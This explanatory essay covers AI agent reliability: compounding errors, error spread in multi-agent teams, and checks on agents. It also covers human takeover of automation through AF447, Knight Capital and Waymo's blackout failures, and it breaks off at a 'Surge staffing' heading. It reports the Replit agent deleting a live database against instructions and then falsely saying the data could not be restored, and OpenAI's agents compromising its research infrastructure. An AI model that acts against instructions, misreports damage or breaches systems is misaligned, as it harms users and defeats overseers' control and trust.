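Suppose a task has t steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is:

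P = pᵗ

With 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks. With 99.9%, it completes 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task, H, that an agent can complete with a chosen probability of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
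|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can manage tasks about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore understate progress, since a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks small when each question is a single step. The table also shows how much shorter tasks must be when high-stakes work requires a higher success rate. An agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step finishes a 693-step task half the time, but it can take only about ten steps if the job demands 99% success.

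### What the formula leaves out

An agent can notice and repair many of its mistakes. A programming agent that writes a faulty line often sees an error message and corrects the line. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it performs like an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of the seven models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

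Sinha and colleagues then rewrote each model's record of earlier turns, varying how many of the answers were wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were less affected by length but remained sensitive to errors in the record. They call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a run of wrong answers another wrong answer fits the pattern.

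Self-conditioning starts only after an agent has made a mistake, so it cannot explain the first mistake in a run or change the chance of a flawless run. It matters most in tasks that can survive a few errors. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards. It still completes 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, but it averages about 2.5 mistakes per task, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%.

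Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, mostly did not show this effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Many current agents use such models, so self-conditioning on simple sums may now be uncommon, though it could persist in messier work. Sinha and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs from three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with an agent repeating an earlier mistake or building on it. They made this judgment without a controlled comparison.

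### Reliability measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
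|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose quickly, and the longer tasks succeeded more often than simple compounding predicts. If a typical task in the longer group takes twice as long as one in the shorter group, and every hour carries the same risk of failure, the longer group's success rate should be the square of the shorter group's, or 5% in March and 21% in October.

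Repair could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents complete 80% of the easy three-hour tasks and 12% of the hard ones, for an average of 46%. Doubling the length reduces the two rates to 64% and about 1%, for an average of 33%, which is close to the measured 35% without any repair. Another possible explanation is that researchers keep the least promising long tasks for themselves.

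*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

People also still supply part of the reliability, so a company that removed them would get worse results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in an earlier set of OpenAI's measurements, from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

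The improvement extends beyond OpenAI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that publicly available models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

Progress in software may not carry over to other fields. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that software is unusual because programs can test an agent's output and reveal errors soon after they occur. In law, a qualified person has to check the work. A long-term plan may have no correct answer to check against, so an early mistake can affect every later step before anyone finds it. The report also distinguishes capability (success under given conditions) from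 reliability (success every time). An agent that solves a hard problem once in five attempts is useful to a researcher who can discard the failures, but not to a hospital that acts on the first answer.

### How an error spreads between agents

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, which pass their results to one another as messages. One agent's mistake then becomes part of another's instructions or evidence. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this by following a single false claim through a team. An agent counts as adopting the claim when its output states or depends on it.

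Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. In the next round it becomes:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The first term counts agents that keep the claim, and the second those that newly adopt it.

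Repeated exposure raises the risk quickly. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 for teams in which everyone talks to everyone. At that value, an agent that reads the claim from one teammate has a 37% chance of adopting it, which rises to 60% with two teammates and 75% with three. All three messages may repeat one original mistake and so contain no more evidence than a single message, but the model still counts each as a separate chance for the agent to adopt the claim.

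An early error tends to grow when βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the team's network of connections, which measures how strongly messages can circulate and reinforce one another. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4 and βρ is 1.48, compared with a fitted δ of 0.025. The condition resembles the one for r in the branching model, but it can understate the risk. In a strictly one-way chain, no message returns to its sender, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no lasting growth, even though the error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

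### Who talks to whom

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent in each task an outdated notice about where to find some data, and tracked how many agents relied on it. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, where a central agent assigns work to the others, it spread to the whole team once the central agent adopted it. In teams where all the agents shared their messages, it reached almost every agent within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

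The starting point mattered greatly in the star-shaped teams:

| Framework | Error starts with the central agent | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% of agents adopt it | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A worker's error has to pass through the central agent to reach anyone else, whereas the central agent's own error goes straight to everyone.

These rates are probably higher than those for ordinary slips, because the researchers put the outdated notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which developers design agents to follow. When they instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the team's final product less than 12% of the time in nearly every combination of framework and task, although the rate was 47% for one framework on logic and calculation problems. An error in a project's initial instructions therefore seems much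 more dangerous than a similar error in a passing message.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder because other work already depends on the error, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured how many rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before a correction, which was 1.0 when they stepped in at the second message and 3.9 at the sixth. That number grows with delay almost by definition, and it does not show whether agents resisted the correction. The fitted curves also need caution, because the researchers chose β and δ separately to match the spread they observed in each team structure, and did not use the model to predict the spread in a new team.

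### Errors that shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite tendency. They asked chains of two or three agents to write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each agent revising what came before. They split every response into separate claims and scored each from 0 to 1 according to how poorly the evidence supported it, using reference facts and a language model as judge. Their main measure divides the last agent's average score by the first agent's:

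A = H_last / H_first

A is above 1 when unsupported content grows along the chain and below 1 when it shrinks. Over 500 runs, A was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. Between one agent and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% became less serious, and 7% became worse.

The headline figures overstate how much the later agents repaired. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct always went third, because each model's average score exactly matches the average for that position. LLaMA also had the lowest scores of the three models, so part of the improvement could come from the change of model. In a separate test that varied the order, which allows a fairer comparison, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 when it wrote last. Reading earlier drafts therefore seems to have cut its unsupported content by about a fifth.

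Although errors shrank along the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent scored 0.792. Later agents deleted about 11% of the tracked claims and wrongly "corrected" or removed another 4%, so some true statements disappeared along with the false ones. An agent that looked up documents before writing left more unsupported content than the chain did, but it was more accurate, at 0.815.

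The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every model's training data covers photosynthesis, so a later agent can reject a false statement about it. But no model is trained on where one company keeps its data, so an agent that reads an outdated notice has nothing to check it against. The studies also measure different things. An average over many claims can fall while one of them spreads to the whole team, and in high-stakes work one wrong dose or account number may be the only claim that matters.

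### How team structure affects success

The best comparison of team structures is Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, software repair, web research and planning in Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

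| Structure | Success, all tasks | Financial analysis | Game planning | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, results joined unchecked | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that discuss and agree | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% | 26.1 |
| Coordinator that assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus discussion | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% | 44.3 |

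Every kind of team did better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, but worse at planning, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although only the agent doing the crafting was necessary. Messages between the agents used up computing budget that the single agent spent on the task.

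The study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures create, not counts of failed tasks. Separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so failures rose by a factor of only about 1.2. The 17.2 figure also cannot measure errors spreading from one agent to another, because the separate agents exchanged no messages. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

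The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but the results do not cover cases where a company gives a team more computing power than it would give one agent. The models are also more than a year old. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern continues, there will be fewer tasks on which a team is worth using as models improve.

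### When an agent damages a live system

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

The agent ran a destructive command against instructions and gave false information about how to repair the damage. The command could do this damage only because the agent also had permission to change the live database. Its instructions banned changes, but nothing in the database enforced the ban. If the agent had been working on a test copy, the same command would have set the work back only a few minutes. In the terms used for conventional systems, the permission was a latent fault and the agent's mistake was the trigger. Replit's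 chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of test and live databases, which protects live data even if the agent makes the same mistake again.

In a later and larger incident, OpenAI discovered on July 20, 2026, that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security. Containers are closed-off software environments that limit what a program can reach. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement-learning training on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. Like Replit's response, OpenAI's focused on what agents could reach, but it was much more disruptive because shutting down a shared service affects everyone who uses it.

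The two incidents show why a success rate is an incomplete measure of risk. Two agents that each fail 1% of the time are equally reliable, but one that can delete customer records can do far more harm than one that can only edit a draft. The incidents do not show how often agents cause damage, because companies do not publish how many tasks ended safely.

### Checking, undoing and coordinating

Asking an agent to check its own work is the easiest safeguard to add, but it has mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first. But the checks filled up the limited amount of text the models could process, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it had without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the record worked better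 because it also removed old errors, though this is possible only when the agent no longer needs the earlier information.

Checks from outside the agent did better. Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into separate claims and compares each with a record of confirmed facts. It sends contradictory claims back for rewriting. It has three settings for uncertain claims: verify them all, verify only those from influential agents, or pass them on with a warning. The researchers inserted a plain false claim, and the table gives the percentage of tasks that still ended with a usable result free of that error.

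| Safeguard | MetaGPT | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify all uncertain claims | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Verify those from influential agents | 93.3 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Pass uncertain claims on with a warning | 91.7 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 80.0 | 96.7 | 73.3 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 40.8 | 8.3 | 44.2 |

The whole-message filter kept the error out of the final product at least 95% of the time, but mostly by preventing the team from finishing. It would have ranked among the best on a safety test that counted only errors. Passing claims on with a warning did almost as well as verifying them all, and on MetaGPT it used about a third as much computing. However, the researchers had built a reference collection for the program to consult, which many real projects lack. Without one, the checker may be another language model, which can make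 the same errors as the first.

Detecting an error helps little if the system then carries on. In a harder test, only 2.2% of unprotected runs avoided the error. Without its power to block and return messages, the protective program raised that figure to just 3.1% and used almost five times as much computing as the unprotected runs.

The ability to undo work also reduces the average number of steps needed to finish a long task. Suppose an agent with 99% reliability per step attempts a 100-step task and discovers any mistake only at the end. It needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If it saves and checks its work every ten steps, it has to repeat only the faulty group of ten, and the average falls to about 111 steps. This assumes that the check finds every mistake and that the agent can return to the saved state. An agent can restore a file or a database from a copy, but it cannot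 easily recall a payment or an email, so those actions need a check beforehand.

Central coordination reduces some errors and adds others. In the Google study, agents under a coordinator left out necessary earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for separate agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 16.8%. Misunderstandings between agents, which cannot occur when agents never communicate, appeared in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and in 12.4% when the agents also talked among themselves. The coordinator recovered most of the performance lost by dividing the work, but it did no better than one agent and took almost four times as many turns.

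A coordinator's own mistakes also spread furthest. Suppose an error is equally likely to start with any member of a five-agent LangGraph team. At the rates Xie and colleagues measured, it would reach 28% of the team on average, and the coordinator's errors would account for nearly three-quarters of the spread. It therefore makes sense to check the coordinator most carefully when resources are limited. On MetaGPT and AutoGen, verifying only the uncertain claims from influential agents took less than half the resources of verifying them all, with similar results, but on LangGraph it saved almost nothing.

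## What happens when people have to take over

The last check on an AI agent is often a person who approves a payment or sorts out a failed task. Older automation depends on people in the same way. An autopilot returns control to the pilots when it can no longer handle the conditions, and a driverless car sends a question to a remote helper when its software is uncertain.

The person taking over has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and act before time runs out. Suppose a plant will overheat 60 seconds after its controller fails. An operator who has been running the plant by hand might need 5 seconds to notice, 15 to understand and 10 to act, which leaves 30 seconds to spare. An operator who has spent three hours watching the controller might need 20, 50 and 20 seconds for the same steps, and would be 30 seconds too late even with the same training and controls.

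### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with conventional control systems, mainly in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult conditions.

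Bainbridge argued that automation also takes away what people need for this task. Skills fade without practice. Operators who control a plant by hand know how it has been behaving, and Bainbridge noted that they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to gain this knowledge. Someone responding to an alarm does not have that time. Supervisors cannot make up for this by watching more closely, because even motivated people struggle to pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

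As automation becomes more reliable, people get less practice at taking over. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year with an autopilot that fails once in 1,000 hours has to take over about every 15 months. If the autopilot fails only once in 100,000 hours, the average wait is 125 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. In a later paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that have since caused incidents and accidents.

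Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Practising hand-flying would therefore restore only some of the skills a pilot needs.

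Pilots who lack confidence in their own flying may also avoid practising it. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are reluctant to switch off any automation, in both routine and abnormal situations. Some newer pilots start with less experience too. *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) reports that one modern training route reduces a student's time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120.

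None of this means that less automation would be safer. The accident rate from failed takeovers is:

accident rate = f × h

Here f is how often a person has to take over and h is the chance that they fail to recover. Suppose better automation reduces f from once in 1,000 hours to once in 100,000, while lack of practice raises h from 5% to 50%. Accidents then fall from one in 20,000 hours to one in 200,000, even though the person is ten times as likely to fail when they take over. Airline accidents per million flights also fell, by 60% between 2001 and 2019, according to Mohrmann. Many things besides automation improved in those years, so the figure cannot show how much automation contributed.

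### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of eighteen experiments comparing degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

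The harm was most likely to appear when automation recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. If a system highlights an unusual pressure reading, the operator still has to work out what to do, but if it recommends closing a particular valve, the operator can skip that reasoning and has less understanding of their own to draw on when the recommendation is wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, add that an operator who cannot understand a recommendation in time may either ignore it or follow it blindly. They illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic control system and report no measurements.

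Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a realistic simulation of nuclear plant work and did not find it. They argued in 2020 that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not apply to professionals in complex workplaces. Experienced crew members have colleagues, procedures and several independent displays, so losing one automated function may affect them less than it affects a volunteer who has just learned a computer task.

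Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off, and it may have had too few participants to detect one. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. The experiment's weaknesses are serious, but they leave open whether the effect exists in real plants.

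The dispute later turned to what counts as a failure. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises a critique by Skraaning and colleagues, who distinguish single-component failures from failures that involve several systems, and from designs that do not allow for the limits of human ability. In the last kind, the automation may work as designed while the operator expects something else. An experiment that simply switches off a helpful function does not test this kind of failure.

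Such mismatches are common even among professionals. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19% and 86% of the pilots gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the case. Because the results varied so much, it is more useful to find the particular behaviours that most pilots misunderstand than to ask whether pilots understand their automation in general.

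The trade-off is therefore well supported in laboratory tasks, but its size in expert work is unknown. Designers can still act on it, since keeping operators involved in choosing actions has fairly small drawbacks when they have time.

### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, tracing what the automation did at each stage. According to Woods, they found that automated systems sometimes counteracted or overrode the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation, or hid another system's faulty behaviour.

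A missing alert could delay the diagnosis, a false one could prompt the wrong action, and a flood of alerts could hide the cue that mattered. At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms sounded in the early stages of the accident. At five seconds each, an operator would need more than eight minutes to read and dismiss a hundred alarms.

Crews were also sometimes unsure which system had authority over which part of the aircraft, and the automation could change its own settings without clearly showing the change. Control then passed to the crew in what Woods calls "bumpy, large, and late transfers", as it did on flight 006. The automation's misbehaviour could speed up events and could happen in a busy phase of flight, when the crew had less time than they expected.

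In the same analysis, crews played a central role in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation. Removing the crew would therefore remove the part of the system that most often fixes problems in the other parts. However, the analysis does not compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones, so its eighteen cases cannot settle the argument about the lumberjack effect.

### Air France flight 447

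On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Its autopilot was conventional automation following fixed rules. At 2:10:05, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The automatic engine control then disconnected too. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so the two co-pilots had to take over.

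Unlike the autopilot on flight 006, which masked a gradual decompensation until it had no control left, the autopilot on flight 447 disconnected immediately, while the aircraft was still flying normally. The French investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 report that the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine thrust roughly the same, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the readings were correct again.

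Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed, and 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot mostly kept it raised. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

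The instruments gave conflicting cues. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the display had no message that made this clear. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots where to steer, kept disappearing and coming back, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning was the most misleading cue. It was designed to ignore readings taken at very low measured speeds, so it stopped when the stall was deepest. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem.

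The crew had also never trained for unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude, where an aircraft responds more sharply to the controls than near the ground. Their manual skill and their understanding of the situation were both weak at once, and they had no time to improve either.

The handover did not make the accident inevitable. The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases in which crews had lost reliable airspeed readings, and none ended in a loss of control. Not all of those crews followed the official procedure, but they avoided large control movements. This suggests that a loss of airspeed readings was usually survivable even with imperfect training, and that the size of the first response mattered more than a quick diagnosis.

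### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The failure was in conventional trading software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC detailed the failure in a 2013 order against the company.

Over the previous few days, Knight had installed new code on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a marker in each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 the company moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold for each order, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling after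 orders were complete.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Engineers then had to diagnose the fault while the losses grew. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old Power Peg function as well. If the eight servers shared the flagged orders equally, removing the code raised the proportion of those orders that activated Power Peg from one in eight to all of them.

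Rolling back was reasonable given what the engineers believed, but the previous version was safe only if no order carried the flag, and incoming orders still did. Testing the rollback on one server would have revealed the mistake at an eighth of the rate of loss, but people tend to change everything at once in an emergency.

Even without finding the cause, the engineers could have limited the damage by disconnecting all eight servers, which would have stopped the trading. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Unlike the exchange that paused trading during the Flash Crash, Knight had no automatic stop. If the losses built up evenly, a rule to disconnect after five minutes of unexplained trading would have avoided almost 90% of them. But customers would have temporarily lost service,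 and some disconnections would have been unnecessary.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Flight 447 had three pilots for one aircraft, whereas a driverless taxi company shares a small group of people among thousands of cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question and can accept or reject the answer.

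On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars, which use machine learning to drive, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the arrangement for human help failed. Cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, then waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check out of caution when it had far fewer cars, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

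Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a fuller account. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

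Those stops include ordinary traffic jams, so the number overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent. It also counts every stop, so the same car can be counted more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is almost twice as many as were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

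Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun had set a few minutes before 5 p.m., so darkness and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder to judge. The total was not especially large. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which would be about 20 a minute if spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension. Seventy agents, each taking a minute per request, could handle 70 a minute. Either the requests were heavily concentrated in the last hour, or each took much longer than a minute, or far fewer agents were available. Waymo has not published figures that would show which. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies would tell a Senate inquiry how often their remote assistants step in.

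### How a shared reserve runs out

A local problem can exhaust such a reserve. Suppose 70 agents each take a minute to answer a question, and 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour. The agents receive 50 questions a minute and can answer 70. Then a blackout affects 800 of the cars, which begin to ask every ten minutes. The agents now receive about 117 questions a minute but can still answer only 70.

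The queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car asks nothing new. If a car takes an average of R minutes to get its answer, the system settles where:

800/(10 + R) + 2,200/(60 + R) = 70

This gives an R of 10.6 minutes. At any moment, about 410 of the 800 cars in the blackout are stopped, as are about 330 cars outside it, unless the company answers those cars' questions first. Each question is easy and the agents never make a mistake, but the cars still wait because the agents are working at full capacity.

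Real conditions can be worse than this, because a stopped car creates problems for others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may then require moving another first, which is difficult for an agent who answers each car's question separately.

### What the city experienced

Waymo's shortage of people also took up the time of the city's emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

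A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo said it knew of two occasions when emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city counted at least four.

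The city's records probably omit many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. The city also could not separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, which stranded human drivers too. Still, the firefighters met the first blocked road at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the surge cannot explain every blockage.

Suspending the service was a form of load shedding, but it worked slowly because Waymo's empty cars still had to park or cross more dark junctions to reach a depot. Incidents reported to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

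There had also been a smaller warning on June 8, 2025. During another emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response, and the problem ended only after the mayor texted Waymo. An engineer looking for the next saturated reserve could have identified the hotline from its waiting times.

### A good safety record and a fleet-wide failure

Two studies that count different kinds of crash both found that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study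 of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These averages are little help in predicting whether many cars will fail together. Two fleets of 800 cars could have the same average but fail very differently. In the first, each car gets stuck on one day in 400, independently of the others, so the city has to clear about two a day. In the second, all 800 get stuck on the same day, once every 400 days. The average is still two a day, but no city can clear 800 cars at once. Crash statistics also leave out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything.

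On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. One car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It was the second such pause of the year. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and that its cars continued to drive on city streets.

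The safety record and the ban are consistent. Construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so a fault that appears only there can barely affect the average, even though every car with the same software may have it. Halting the freeway rides was far less disruptive than halting the whole service would have been, and it allowed the driving with the strongest safety evidence to continue.

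### Training for surprise

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave eighteen airline pilots several familiar emergencies in a simulator, including a stall, sometimes in the form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded quickly and consistently to the training versions, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same emergencies surprised them. A high score on a predictable test may therefore reflect a pilot's familiarity with the test.

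Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy with twenty pilots. Ten practised a set of control problems in a predictable order, and the other ten practised the same problems in varied, unpredictable conditions. The second group took longer to identify the problems during practice but did better in a surprise test afterwards, so an airline that judged the training by progress during the sessions would have chosen the worse method.

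The experiment was small, and because it tested pilots soon after training, it cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Pilots in a simulator also do not experience the fear or fatigue of a real emergency at night. But the change in method requires few extra resources, because both groups practised the same problems.

Mohrmann argues that pilots also need to practise handling situations that no procedure fits, by questioning their assumptions and comparing several explanations for what they see. Airlines have spent decades training crews to follow procedures exactly, with good results, and a crew that questioned everything would be slow and unpredictable in a routine emergency. Mohrmann therefore proposes that the pilot's role combine following procedures with questioning assumptions. The proposal is plausible for a failure like that of flight 447, but it is based on an interpretation of past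 accidents and has not yet been shown to reduce them.

### Surge staffing

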